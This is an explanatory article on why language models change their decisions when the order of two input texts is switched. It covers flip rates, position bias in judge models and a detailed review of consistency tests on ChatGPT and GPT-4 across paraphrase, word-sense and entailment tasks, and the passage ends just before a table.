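# Input-order invariance in language model classification: why switching the order of two sentences changes a model's decision

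## What it means for a decision not to depend on input order

A decision about two texts is input-order invariant if it comes out the same whichever text is given first. Some questions should always be decided this way because of what they mean. If one sentence means the same as another, the second also means the same as the first, so their order doesn't affect the correct answer. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often change their decisions on such questions when the order is switched. Computer scientists have been measuring this failure since at least 2019, first in smaller models trained for a single task and later in chatbots.

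Jang and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT whether two sentences mean the same thing, presenting them in both orders. In one sentence, a man asks in the evening for "six pepperoni pizzas and two six-packs of soft drinks", and officers deliver them. In the other, he asks for "six pizzas and soda", and police deliver them. With the longer sentence first, ChatGPT answered yes and added that the second sentence was a simplified version of the first. With the shorter sentence first, it answered no, saying that the pizzas and the drinks were of different types. The dataset labels the pair "equivalent", but ChatGPT's answers would be inconsistent even if that label were wrong, because a reasonable person could defend either answer but not both.

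### From a prompt to a label

The experimenter gives a chatbot both sentences in one prompt rather than in separate slots. In the pizza example, the prompt contained "Sentence 1:" and a sentence, "Sentence 2:" and a sentence, the question whether both mean the same thing, and finally "Answer:". Software splits this string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses the whole string to compute a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated logits. This gives every token, including "Yes" and "No", a probability of coming next.

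The most direct way to get a label is to take the larger of those two shares. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, do this for multiple-choice questions, where the label is the option letter with the highest next-token probability. Jang and Lukasiewicz instead let ChatGPT write out its answer and took the label from the text, cleaning up the few irregular answers by hand. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) combine the two methods. They had models write brief reasoning and a confidence number, then a single-token verdict, and recorded the logits at that last step. Access to the probabilities matters for what follows because a written "Yes" looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.51 or 0.99.

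Switching the two sentences changes the position and context of every word, and most chatbots can use only the earlier words when processing each word. The model therefore runs a different computation. Nothing in the procedure forces the two results to agree, so any agreement comes from training.

A fine-tuned classifier, an older and smaller design, also receives the two sentences as one sequence, in one order. It is a pre-trained model that has been trained further on labelled examples of one task. *Striking a Balance* (Kumar and Joshi, 2022) describes such a classifier built on BERT, a widely used language model from Google. The input starts with a special marker, followed by the two sentences with a separator marker between them. After many layers of processing, a small network converts the vector at the front marker into a probability for each label.

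### Which tasks should ignore order

Write f(x, y) for the label that a classifier gives when text x comes first and text y second. A task is order-invariant, or symmetric, when its correct label satisfies

f(x, y) = f(y, x)

for every pair. Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, a set of consistency tests for language models, name two conditions for this. The input must consist of two texts, and the two must have equal standing. A yes/no question about a passage fails the second condition, since the question depends on the passage and the passage does not depend on the question.

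Paraphrase detection, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, meets both conditions. So does the same-word-sense task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, as with "master" in "One of the old masters" and "A master of the violin". The third recurring task in this research, entailment, asks whether the second sentence must be true if the first one is. Order matters in this task because "a poodle is asleep" entails "a dog is asleep", but not the reverse, so only some entailment labels stay correct when the sentences are switched.

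The relation between the texts has to be symmetric, but the content of each text does not. Kumar and Joshi give the pair "Is consciousness possible without self-awareness?" and "Is self-awareness possible without consciousness?". Each question treats its two concepts differently, and the questions are not paraphrases, whichever one a reader sees first. Kumar and Joshi's BERT classifier labelled them paraphrases in one order but not in the other.

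In a preference task, by contrast, switching the texts should reverse the model's answer. The model, called a judge model, must pick one of two texts, such as the better of two answers to a question. If it picks the first text and the experimenter then switches the order, it should pick the second, because the same text is now in that position. A judge that answers "A" both times has contradicted itself, because "A" refers to a different text each time. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, states that a stable judge reverses its A and B decisions after a switch and keeps its ties. In probabilities, P("first") in one order should equal 1 − P("first") in the other. Kumar and Joshi call such tasks anti-symmetric.

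Two other kinds of reordering leave the texts where they are, and experiments on them test different things. One kind rearranges the answer options. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) asks each yes/no question twice, once with A meaning yes and once with B meaning yes. The two versions led to different answers in 18 to 28 of 32 invented cases, depending on how the prompt presented the case. The other kind rearranges the worked examples that a prompt may show before the real question. *Test-Time Symmetrization* (2026) tried this on short film reviews that a model had to label positive or negative. The model was right 96% of the time, and only 6–8% of the reviews were sensitive to the order of the examples.

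A clean experiment on text order holds both of these constant. For example, one of the prompts that Jang and Lukasiewicz used for paraphrases ends with the list "Yes, No", which stays the same when the sentences are swapped. This separation is harder in a preference task because the texts are themselves the options, usually labelled A and B. A judge that favours the first text then behaves identically to one that favours the letter A, unless the experimenter also varies the letters.

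### Measuring dependence on order

The basic procedure is the swap test: ask the same question twice with the texts in opposite orders and compare the answers. A pair on which the two answers are incompatible is a flip. The flip rate is the share of tested pairs that flip. For an order-invariant task with N pairs,

flip rate = (number of pairs with f(x, y) ≠ f(y, x)) / N.

Jang and Lukasiewicz call this quantity symmetric inconsistency and found values from 5% to 45% for ChatGPT, depending on the task. For a preference task, Shaik and colleagues convert each verdict from a position to the text in that position before counting disagreements.

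The flip rate needs no correct labels, and it detects changes in a model's decisions that accuracy can miss. Jang and colleagues illustrate this with ten invented pairs whose correct label is always "true". A model gets the last two wrong in the original order and the first two wrong in the switched order. Its accuracy is 80% both times, but its decisions on four of the ten pairs have flipped.

With two possible labels, a model that is 80% accurate in both orders cannot flip more often than this. Every flip contains exactly one wrong answer, and the model gives only four wrong answers across the two orders. Ok and colleagues prove the corresponding limit for multiple-choice options. High accuracy therefore limits how often a model can flip, but doesn't rule out flips. A low flip rate is weak evidence of accuracy, since a model that answers "yes" to everything never flips.

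Jang and colleagues also tested people, giving five annotators 30 paraphrase questions each, and report an inconsistency of 0.7. If that figure is a percentage, like the others in the paper, it amounts to about one answer in 150. The test was tiny, but it supports the common-sense view that people find this rule easy to follow.

The conditioned flip rate counts only the pairs that the model labelled correctly in the original order. In the ten-pair example, eight pairs qualify and two of them flip, so the conditioned rate is 25%, against a plain rate of 40%. Jang and Lukasiewicz introduced it because some consistency rules apply only to pairs with a certain correct label. For example, if neither of two sentences entails the other, "not entailment" is correct in both orders. If a model answers "entailment" in the first order and "not entailment" in the second, the first answer is wrong, but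 the two answers don't contradict each other, because entailment often holds in only one direction. The conditioned rate leaves out such pairs, so it doesn't count them as inconsistencies. For paraphrases the rule holds whatever the correct label is, and Jang and Lukasiewicz give no conditioned rate there. With two labels, the conditioned rate is the share of right answers that become wrong when the order is switched, and it leaves out the wrong answers that become right.

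A classifier can give the same label after a switch but lose nearly all of its confidence, for example by moving from 0.95 to 0.55. Kumar and Joshi therefore hold that a symmetric classifier should also give similar confidence scores in both orders, which they measure using the correlation and the mean squared difference between the two sets of scores. On a standard collection of news paraphrases, their BERT classifier gave the same label in both orders for 91.1% of pairs, and the mean squared difference between its scores was 0.017, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean squared difference is useful alongside the correlation because the correlation would still be perfect if every score dropped by the same amount after a switch.

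### Position bias and plain noise

In a preference task, flips can favor the first or second position. An overall tendency to choose the text in one position is called position bias. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports it as the share of questions on which the first-shown answer won most of the votes. This was 21 of 29 for GPT-4o-mini and 17 of 29 for GPT-4.1-mini, though the GPT-4.1-mini result could easily be due to chance.

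Position bias and flip rate are separate measures, and a study that reports only one of them can mislead. If a model picks the same item in both orders, it chooses the first position once and the second position once. Only flips can therefore create a position bias, and flips in opposite directions cancel out. A model could flip on a third of all pairs and show no position bias. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which reruns political science studies with language models, includes two studies in which the model flipped at almost the same rate, 8.8% and 8.5%. The model leaned towards the second-listed item by 3.6 percentage points in the first study, but its lean was only 0.3 points in the other. The cause of a single flip is also unclear, since, as Shaik and colleagues point out, it may come from a general preference for one position or from something about that particular pair.

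The change may also be random. Chatbots usually pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can yield different answers. To measure this effect, researchers can repeat the question in the same order and see how often the answer changes. Shaik and colleagues made their models deterministic (always taking the most probable token) and repeated 100 comparisons, and no verdict changed. Switching the texts in those 100 comparisons changed between 19 and 47 verdicts, depending on the judge, so in that experiment the switch was responsible. In *JEV versus LLMs*, 493 repeated requests gave the same winner 98.6% of the time, so noise does not explain most of the flips above.

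Ok and colleagues ran the same check on three closed OpenAI models, this time reordering the options of multiple-choice questions, and got a much less clear-cut result.

| Model | Answer changes when the same order is repeated | Answer changes when the options are reordered |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

The difference is larger than chance would explain only for gpt-6-luna. Someone who ran only the reordering would have reported order sensitivity in all three models. The experiment reordered options, not texts, but the lesson applies to any swap test on a model that samples its answers.

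Even without a control that repeats the same order, a very high flip rate can rule out one simple kind of noise. If a judge has a fixed favourite in each pair and picks it with probability p, independently each time, its decisions in the two orders disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) applies this limit to a panel of judge models. Gemma, an open model from Google, picked different winners in the two orders in 78.8% of comparisons, too many for that kind of noise to explain. A judge that ignores the content and picks the first position with probability q disagrees with itself with probability q² + (1 − q)², and q = 0.88 gives approximately Gemma's rate. Two other judges in the panel, Llama and Qwen, stayed below 50%, so their flip rates alone aren't enough to distinguish noise from a weaker preference for one position.

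### Splitting the score into m and d

All these measures count or average over many pairs. A little arithmetic shows what has to happen within one pair for it to flip. Let s be the log-odds of "yes":

s = ln( P("yes") / P("no") ).

Softmax uses the same denominator for both probabilities, so s equals the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". "Yes" is more probable when s is positive, "no" is more probable when s is negative, and the two are equally probable when s is zero. If only these two answers are considered, the probability of "yes" is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

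A swap test yields two such numbers, s(x, y) and s(y, x). Let m be their average and d half their difference:

m = ( s(x, y) + s(y, x) ) / 2

d = ( s(x, y) − s(y, x) ) / 2

The two scores are then m + d and m − d. The label flips when one of them is positive and the other negative, which is to say when their product, m² − d², is below zero. So the pair flips exactly when |d| is larger than |m|. (When the two are equal, one score sits at zero and the label there is a tie.)

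If m = 0.4 and d = 0.9, the scores are 1.3 and −0.5, the probabilities of "yes" are about 0.79 and 0.38, and the pair flips. If m is 3 and d is still 0.9, the scores are 3.9 and 2.1, the probabilities are about 0.98 and 0.89, and the answer is "yes" both times. Order changes the score by the same amount in both cases, but the first pair flips because its m is close to 0, where "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

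A model's flip rate therefore depends on the pairs as well as on the model. A test set full of borderline cases will produce more flips than a set of obvious ones, even if the switch shifts every score equally. Ok and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reordered options, with more flips on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. Given one question that flipped and one that did not, the one that flipped had the smaller gap between those probabilities about 85% of the time. They do not claim that the uncertainty causes the flips. A single order also can't show how close a pair is, because it shows only the sum m + d. A score of 1.3 could belong to the pair above, which flips, or to a pair with m = 1.3 and d = 0, whose score does not depend on order.

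For preference tasks the same split works with the signs rearranged. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) writes a judge's verdict in favour of the first position as q + b in one order and −q + b in the other. Swapping the texts reverses the sign of the preference q but leaves the position effect b unchanged. Half the difference of the two verdicts therefore gives the preference, half the sum gives the position effect, and the choice flips when |b| is larger than |q|. The judges gave verdicts from −2 to 2 rather than log-odds, but the algebra is the same. Two of them, DeepSeek and Qwen, had the same average position effect of −0.33, a lean towards the second position. Their average preferences were −0.52 and −0.16, so the position effect was much larger relative to preference in Qwen's verdicts.

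One use of the split is to take the average m as the answer and discard d. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting judge models, does this on the log-odds scale, with a single position term for each judge. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives a result slightly closer to one half whenever order has an effect. In the example with m = 0.4, averaging the log-odds gives a probability of 0.60 and averaging the probabilities gives 0.58. With two orders, both averages always fall on the same side of one half, so the choice between them affects the stated confidence but not the label.

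Any two numbers are equal to their average plus and minus half their difference, so the split into m and d holds for every model and every pair, including pairs where m has the wrong sign. It would therefore be a mistake to read m as the model's real opinion and d as an error added to it. The split determines how large the effect of order must be to overturn a label, but it does not explain where d comes from or why d is large for one pair and close to zero for another.

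## ChatGPT and GPT-4 on four sentence-pair tasks

The pizza example comes from an experiment by Jang and Lukasiewicz, who ran swap tests on four tasks. They used the May 2023 version of ChatGPT and the July 2023 version of GPT-4, which was OpenAI's more capable model at the time. OpenAI has since replaced both, so the flip rates below do not describe current chatbots. The experiment is still useful because Jang and Lukasiewicz also tested three commonly suggested remedies: a different prompt, worked examples and a larger model.

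### The benchmark and the prompts

The test pairs come from BECEL, which Jang and colleagues had built a year earlier for fine-tuned classifiers. BECEL contains 19 test sets. Each one takes an existing dataset, changes its inputs in one particular way and specifies how the answers of a consistent model should respond. Some sets reword a sentence, some negate it, and four switch the two input texts:

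- MRPC, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, asks whether two news sentences mean the same thing (3,668 pairs).
- WiC, short for Word-in-Context, is the same-word-sense task (5,428 pairs).
- RTE, short for Recognising Textual Entailment, asks whether a statement follows from a short passage (1,241 pairs).
- SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, asks the same about descriptions of everyday scenes, with the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral (3,237 pairs).

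In MRPC and WiC, the correct label doesn't depend on the order of the sentences, so every pair can be switched. For the two entailment datasets, BECEL keeps only pairs whose correct label should stay the same after the switch, namely those labeled "not entailment" in RTE and "contradiction" in SNLI. The RTE figures are still disputable, because entailment can hold in only one direction, so a "not entailment" pair may become an entailment when switched.

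Jang and Lukasiewicz sampled 200 pairs from each dataset. They used two prompts without worked examples. The first comes from EleutherAI, an open research group. For paraphrases it is the prompt from the pizza example, and for RTE it consists of the passage, the statement and "True or False?", in that order. Wei and colleagues wrote the second for an earlier study. In it, the model must decide whether two sentences "have the same meaning", or whether "we can conclude" the statement from the paragraph above, and choose from a list of permitted answers. Jang and Lukasiewicz tested a third condition only on ChatGPT, adding two worked examples to the first prompt.

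The appendix prints a sample of each prompt, and both WiC samples repeat the first sentence where the second should be. This is probably a mistake in the printed table. If the experiment had used the second prompt in that form, ChatGPT would have been comparing a sentence with itself, and it is hard to see why it would have changed its answer on almost a quarter of the pairs.

### The flip rates

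The table shows the flip rates that Jang and Lukasiewicz report, in percent, with any conditioned rate in brackets. The rates for Electra and T5, which are fine-tuned classifiers built on Google models, come from the BECEL paper.

| Model and prompt | MRPC | WiC | RTE | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, first prompt | 13.0 | 20.0 (25.8) | 45.0 (19.7) | 5.0 (1.4) |
| ChatGPT, second prompt | 14.5 | 23.5 (24.2) | 45.5 (33.3) | 6.5 (3.6) |
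| ChatGPT, first prompt and two examples | 31.0 | 39.5 (43.0) | 55.0 (37.2) | 14.0 (2.3) |
| GPT-4, first prompt | 11.0 | 6.5 (4.1) | 54.5 (20.7) | 2.0 (1.0) |
| GPT-4, second prompt | 9.0 | 9.5 (8.1) | 17.0 (6.9) | 2.5 (2.0) |
| Electra-large, fine-tuned | 5.3 | 7.9 | 6.7 | 6.4 |
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 4.2 | 6.3 | 8.0 | 8.3 |

With the first prompt, ChatGPT changed its answer when the sentences were switched in 26 of the 200 paraphrase pairs and 40 of the 200 word-sense pairs. Its lowest rate was 5.0%, on SNLI. Jang and Lukasiewicz argue that even this rate matters because the rule being broken is so simple. They imagine a medical model that prescribes something else when the same symptoms are listed in a different order. Few people would trust such a model, however rarely its prescriptions changed. However, this example involves reordering items within one text, which their experiment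 did not test.

With the first prompt, switching the sentences changed 25.8% of ChatGPT's right answers on WiC but only 20.0% of all its answers, so, puzzlingly, right answers changed more often than wrong ones. If ChatGPT labelled 60% of the pairs correctly in the original order, the switch turned 15.5% of all pairs from right to wrong and only 4.5% from wrong to right, lowering accuracy to 49%. By the same calculation, the switch lowered accuracy if it started anywhere above 39%.

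The imbalance is odd, because neither order should be harder than the other in an order-invariant task. Jang and Lukasiewicz do not discuss it. ChatGPT's training data may have included the pairs in their published order, or the imbalance may be partly due to chance, which is more plausible if the starting accuracy was closer to 50%.

### Two verdicts and two explanations

In the pizza example, ChatGPT used the same details to justify opposite answers. When it answered yes, it matched "pizzas" to the pepperoni pizzas and "soda" to the soft drinks, but when it answered no, it counted these as differences.

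The explanations are poor evidence of why the answer changed. ChatGPT generates text from left to right, and in both cases its answer was the first word, so the explanation that followed could not have influenced it.

One possible explanation is that ChatGPT in effect judged whether the second sentence follows from the first. This would fit the pizza pair, where it accepted the match only when the longer sentence came first. The longer sentence entails the shorter one, but the shorter one doesn't mention pepperoni and so doesn't entail the longer one. Another paraphrase flip in the appendix to Jang and Lukasiewicz doesn't fit this guess. One sentence reports that a diocese reached a $15 million settlement in 2001, and the other reports the same settlement "for an undisclosed sum". ChatGPT labelled the two "not equivalent" when the more detailed $15 million sentence came first and "equivalent"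 when it came second.

Two examples can't show which pattern is more common, and the paper doesn't report how many flips went in each direction.

### How much of this could be chance

A sample of 200 pairs leaves a wide margin of error. ChatGPT's 13.0% flip rate on MRPC has a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 18%. GPT-4 flipped on 22 pairs, or 11.0%, with an interval of about 7% to 16%. GPT-4's true flip rate could plausibly be anywhere from eight percentage points lower than ChatGPT's to four points higher. On WiC the difference is real, because the intervals, 15% to 26% for ChatGPT and 4% to 11% for GPT-4, do not overlap.

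A model can also answer the same input differently from one run to the next, and a larger sample would not remove this noise. Jang and Lukasiewicz don't report rerunning inputs with the sentences in the same order to measure it. Their appendices omit the decoding settings, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token.

A little algebra shows how much noise could matter. Suppose that a model answers "yes" to a pair with probability p in one order and q in the other, each time independently. The two answers disagree with probability

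p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Asking twice in the first order gives a disagreement with probability 2p(1 − p), and asking twice in the second gives one with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these two from the expression above leaves (p − q)², so

flip probability = average repeat disagreement + (p − q)².

Only the last term comes from order. If ChatGPT had ignored order but given its usual answer to each paraphrase pair only 93% of the time, it would still have changed its answer on 13% of the pairs when the sentences were switched. On WiC, giving its usual answer about 89% of the time would be enough to produce the 20% rate.

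Setting the temperature to zero makes a model choose the most probable token each time, but this may not have removed all the noise. DevelopSense, a software testing website, describes asking gpt-3.5-turbo, a ChatGPT model, whether it always gives consistent results at temperature zero. The model answered no, then answered yes when asked again with the same prompt and settings. The site describes this as a spontaneous test without careful controls, so it shows that answers can change between identical runs but not how often they do.

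Jang and Lukasiewicz also ran BECEL's rewording tests, which are an imperfect substitute for the missing control. These tests keep the sentences in the same order and replace one with a paraphrase. The same algebra applies to any two versions of a question, so the share of answers that changed after rewording is an upper limit on the noise in those pairs. With the first prompt, ChatGPT changed 9.4% of its answers on MRPC, 14.3% on WiC and 11.3% on RTE.

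If the pairs in the two kinds of test are about equally hard, noise explains at most 9.4 of the 13.0 points on MRPC and 14.3 of the 20.0 points on WiC. The noise was probably lower, because rewording can also change an answer. Still, the remaining 3.6 and 5.7 points are small enough to be chance in samples of this size. On RTE, the gap between 11.3% and 45.0% is far too large to be chance. RTE therefore gives the clearest evidence that order changed ChatGPT's answers, although a changed answer on that task need not be a contradiction. Repeating each of the 200 questions in the same order would have shown whether order also changed answers on MRPC and WiC.

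### Fine-tuned classifiers had seen the pairs before

Switching the two sentences changes ChatGPT's decision more often than it changes the classifiers' on both MRPC and RTE, by more than sampling error can explain. On MRPC, ChatGPT's rate is three times that of T5, the better of the two classifiers. On RTE, it is 45.0% against Electra's 6.7%, nearly seven times as high, though Jang and Lukasiewicz describe it as five times higher.

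However, the comparison is unfair to ChatGPT. Jang and colleagues took the switch sets for MRPC, RTE and WiC from the training data, because the development and test sets were small and a program can create the switched pairs. The classifiers had therefore trained on these pairs, in their original order and with the correct labels, for up to ten passes. ChatGPT received no such training from the experimenters.

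The BECEL paper shows how much this helped on WiC, using F1, a score that, like accuracy, rises as a classifier makes fewer mistakes. Electra-large scored 80.7 on the training pairs and 69.0 on pairs it had not seen, and T5-large scored 84.6 and 70.3. A classifier that is right more often in the original order has fewer wrong answers that switching the sentences could correct. Training probably also moved many pairs away from the point where "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Both effects should lower the flip rate, but the size of the advantage is unknown because BECEL doesn't include switch tests on unseen MRPC, RTE or WiC pairs.

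SNLI is the exception, because its switch set doesn't come from the training data. ChatGPT flipped on 5.0% of SNLI pairs, compared with 6.4% for Electra and 8.3% for T5, and both of those rates fall within the interval around ChatGPT's. But this comparison may favor ChatGPT. The models often confused "neutral" with "contradiction", so Jang and Lukasiewicz merged the two labels for their SNLI rewording test, and their example of an SNLI flip also uses the merged label. If they merged the labels throughout, a change from "contradiction" to "neutral" counted as a flip for the classifiers but not for ChatGPT.

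BECEL also includes GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that resembles ChatGPT more closely than the other classifiers do. Like most chatbots, it processes text from left to right, a design called causal attention. It was the only one of BECEL's seven model families to use causal attention alone, and it flipped the most on both order-invariant tasks. On MRPC, its two sizes flipped on 14.5% and 10.6% of pairs, compared with 3.7% to 7.6% for the other twelve classifiers. On WiC, they flipped on 13.1% and 12.5%, compared with 5.1% to 8.9% for the others. Jang and colleagues concluded that models of this kind are unsuited to high consistency.

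Newer models have similar flip rates. In *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024) fine-tuned Falcon-7b and LLaMA-7b, an open model from Meta, on the four datasets and tested them with BECEL. Both models use causal attention. LLaMA flipped on 12.3% of the MRPC pairs and Falcon on 11.9%. ChatGPT's 13.0% is close to these rates, while GPT-4's 6.5% on WiC is well below LLaMA's 11.7%. Causal attention can't be the whole explanation, since FlanT5-XL, a model built like T5, flipped on 11.4% of pairs in both MRPC and WiC.

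T5-XL, the version of that model without Flan's extra training, changed its answer on only 7.4% of the MRPC pairs when the sentences were switched. But Fierro and colleagues also gave it paraphrase pairs in which one sentence had been replaced by its opposite, and it changed its answer on only 5.9% of them. Since T5-XL usually keeps its answer even when the meaning is reversed, its low rate on switched pairs is not a sign of better classification.

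### A different prompt

Jang and Lukasiewicz conclude that better prompts are unlikely to solve the problem. For ChatGPT, they found no statistically significant difference between the two prompts on any consistency test. For GPT-4, they found one only on the RTE switch test, where the flip rate fell from 54.5% to 17.0%, or from 109 pairs to 34.

This exception is larger than most of the other effects in the study. The wording may explain it, because "True or False?" leaves it unclear whether the statement has to follow from the passage or only has to be true, while the question in the second prompt is what "we can conclude" from the paragraph. But ChatGPT stayed at 45% with the same change of wording.

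On the two order-invariant tasks, changing the prompt changed each model's flip rate by at most 3.5 points. This supports the authors' conclusion, but only for the kind of change they tried. They compared two general-purpose prompts without telling the models that sentence order is irrelevant, so the experiment can't show whether doing so would have helped.

The paper also objects on principle that the two prompts mean the same thing, so if one produces more consistent answers, the model's decisions depend on the wording of the question, which is also an inconsistency. This is a fair criticism of the model, but it matters less to someone who wants to compare a million pairs with one fixed prompt and only needs that prompt to work.

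### Worked examples

Adding two worked examples raised ChatGPT's flip rate on all four tasks. It rose from 13.0% to 31.0% on MRPC and from 20.0% to 39.5% on WiC. Both increases are far outside the margin of error. Jang and Lukasiewicz also found several cases in which ChatGPT changed its decision when they switched the order of the two examples and left the sentence pair unchanged.

The examples seem to have made ChatGPT less stable in general on these tasks. Its answers also changed more often after rewording, on 17.2% of MRPC pairs, up from 9.4%, and on 30.3% of WiC pairs, up from 14.3%. The examples may have brought m closer to zero on many pairs, made d larger, or both. It isn't possible to tell which from written answers without probabilities.

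The result is a good reason not to assume that examples make a model more consistent. It is weaker evidence that they can't, because Jang and Lukasiewicz tested examples only with ChatGPT, and only two of them. Their appendices don't include the two examples.

### A larger model

The paper's third conclusion is that larger models are unlikely to be the solution either. It reports that GPT-4 showed no discernible improvement over ChatGPT in 77% of test cases, which covered every kind of consistency measured, including rewording and negation. On the switch tests alone, however, GPT-4 had the lower flip rate in seven of the eight comparisons (four tasks with two prompts each), and in three of them the difference was too large to be chance. The rate fell from 20.0% to 6.5% on WiC with the first prompt, from 23.5% to 9.5% on WiC with the second, and from 45.5% to 17.0% on RTE with the second.

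It is accurate to call GPT-4 "not a solution" if a solution has to end the flips. GPT-4 still flipped on about one in ten paraphrase pairs, hardly fewer than ChatGPT. But it flipped two thirds less often on WiC, a substantial improvement that readers could easily miss if they take "not a solution" to mean "no help".

It is unclear whether size caused the improvement. The paper estimates that GPT-4 is about ten times as large as ChatGPT, but the two models also differ in their training data and methods. BECEL allows a cleaner comparison because it includes a base and a large version of each of its seven model families. The large version flipped less often in six of the seven families on MRPC and in four of the seven on WiC, mostly by less than two points. In these much smaller models, size helped a little on paraphrases and had no clear effect on word senses.

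Jang and Lukasiewicz also argue that training data can't cover every possible variation of a text, and that retraining a large model uses a great deal of money and energy. This is a reasonable objection to collecting paraphrases, which take work to produce and check. It is weaker for switched pairs, since a program can produce those from existing data for almost nothing.

Instruction tuning, the further training on requests and good responses that turns a language model into an assistant, doesn't seem to remove the problem either. Fierro and colleagues compared LLaMA-7b with ten instruction-tuned versions of it, after fine-tuning all of them on the BECEL tasks. They conclude that instruction tuning makes models more consistent in almost all cases, but they base this on rewording, negation and similar tests. In their appendix, which reports the results of switching the sentences, the instruction-tuned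 versions changed their decisions more often than the original in 17 of 20 comparisons on MRPC and WiC. The increases were small, at most 4.2 points, and the ten versions share the same starting model, so the 17 results are not independent.

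## Entailment and similarity, where order may rightly matter

ChatGPT's 45% flip rate on RTE comes from an entailment task, where a changed answer is not always an error. In such a task, the reader assumes that the first text, the premise, is true and decides whether the second, the hypothesis, follows from it. Switching the texts produces a different question, which may have a different answer.

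### Which labels survive a switch

Entailment can hold in one direction but not the other, so neither "entailment" nor "not entailment" is a symmetric label. Contradiction is symmetric, because two sentences contradict each other if they cannot both be true. A premise P contradicts a hypothesis H if P implies not-H, which is equivalent to H implying not-P.

In datasets with three labels, a pair is neutral if the hypothesis may or may not be true given the premise. This label isn't symmetric either. If the premise is "a dog is running", the hypothesis "a brown dog is running" is neutral because the dog could be black, but switching the sentences makes the pair an entailment.

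A finer classification makes the pattern easier to see. *Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (Goodwin, Sinha and O'Donnell, 2020) uses seven relations from natural logic, a system for working out how the meanings of two expressions relate. The table lists these relations with the paper's examples. The last two columns follow from the definitions of the three usual labels.

| Relation | Example | Usual label | Label after a switch |
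|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | pig, pig | entailment | entailment |
| Forward entailment | pig, mammal | entailment | neutral |
| Reverse entailment | mammal, pig | neutral | entailment |
| Negation (exactly one applies) | pig, not pig | contradiction | contradiction |
| Alternation (never both, possibly neither) | pig, cat | contradiction | contradiction |
| Cover (at least one applies, possibly both) | mammal, not pig | neutral | neutral |
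| Independence | hungry, warthog | neutral | neutral |

Switching the two sentences turns forward entailment into reverse entailment and vice versa, and leaves the other five relations unchanged. With seven labels, the correct label after a switch can therefore always be worked out from the original one. With three labels, a neutral pair may be a reverse entailment, which becomes entailment when switched, or an independent pair, which stays neutral. RTE's "not entailment" label has the same ambiguity.

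This is why BECEL treats its two entailment datasets differently. Jang and colleagues found that in RTE the premise is always more specific than the hypothesis. A short statement can't entail a passage with details it leaves out, so "not entailment" should still be correct after a switch, which the label alone would not ensure. They could not guarantee the same for SNLI, so they kept only its contradictions.

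Contradiction is symmetric in logic, but in ordinary language it can depend on the order of the sentences. *Math Natural Language Inference* (de Paiva, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a study of inferences between mathematical sentences, discusses the premise "The axioms resemble those for monoidal Abelian categories" and the hypothesis that they are the axioms for those categories. Some people may see a contradiction, because "resemble" suggests that the axioms differ, while others may see an entailment. Switching the sentences weakens the case for a contradiction, since identical axioms resemble each other. A careful reader could therefore see a contradiction in one order only. Such cases, which depend on what a word suggests beyond its literal meaning, are a reason not to expect perfect symmetry from people or models.

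### What the 45% on RTE consists of

A wrong "entailment" followed by "not entailment" is an error but not a self-contradiction. With the first prompt, this combination accounts for most of ChatGPT's 45%. ChatGPT changed its answer on 90 of the 200 pairs. The conditioned rate reported by Jang and Lukasiewicz means that it changed 19.7% of the answers that were right in the original order. If ChatGPT labelled c pairs correctly, then 0.197c of the changes began with a right answer, and at most 200 − c began with a wrong one. Together they must account for all 90 changes:

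90 ≤ 0.197c + (200 − c).

So c is at most 137, which means that at most 27 of the changes started from a correct answer and at least 63 started from an incorrect answer of entailment. For GPT-4 with this prompt, the same calculation shows that at least 86 of 109 changes started from an incorrect answer of entailment.

The result is less clear for the second prompt, which asks what "we can conclude". ChatGPT's flip rate was almost the same, at 45.5%, but its conditioned rate was 33.3%. These figures show only that at least 37 of the 91 changes began with a wrong answer.

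Neither RTE figure measures self-contradiction. The conditioned rate leaves out all changes that began with a wrong answer, but the changes it keeps aren't contradictions either. "Not entailment" followed by "entailment" is correct if the less specific dog sentence comes first. On RTE the second answer is an error if the premises are more specific than the hypotheses, but it doesn't contradict the first.

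If "not entailment" is correct in both orders, ChatGPT still gave a wrong answer in one of the two orders on 45% of the pairs. But this is mainly a problem of accuracy, because ChatGPT labelled pairs as entailment when they were not.

SNLI is a fairer test of consistency. If a model answers "entailment" in one order and "contradiction" in the other, its answers imply that the premise makes the hypothesis both true and false. ChatGPT changed its answer on only 5.0% of these pairs. In one, the premise was "There is a man climbing as the boy holds the rope", and the hypothesis described a man holding a rope for a boy about to climb a wall. ChatGPT denied the entailment in that order but accepted it after the switch, even though the man and the boy have opposite roles in the two sentences.

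### How earlier studies chose their labels

Researchers disagreed from the start about which labels a swap test should include. Wang, Sun and Xing (2018), in *What If We Simply Swap the Two Text Fragments?*, included neutral pairs as well as contradictions. They were mainly interested in a shortcut that models might be using instead of comparing the two texts. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses for entailment datasets often used words such as "nobody" in contradictions and more general words in entailments, such as "animal" for "dog". A model could learn to guess the label from these words alone. Switching the sentences moves the words into the premise, so the shortcut should stop working.

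Wang and colleagues expected a model that compares meanings to lose accuracy on entailments when the two sentences are switched, but to keep it on contradictions and neutral pairs. The table shows the percentage of pairs to which each of six models gave the original label, before and after the switch.

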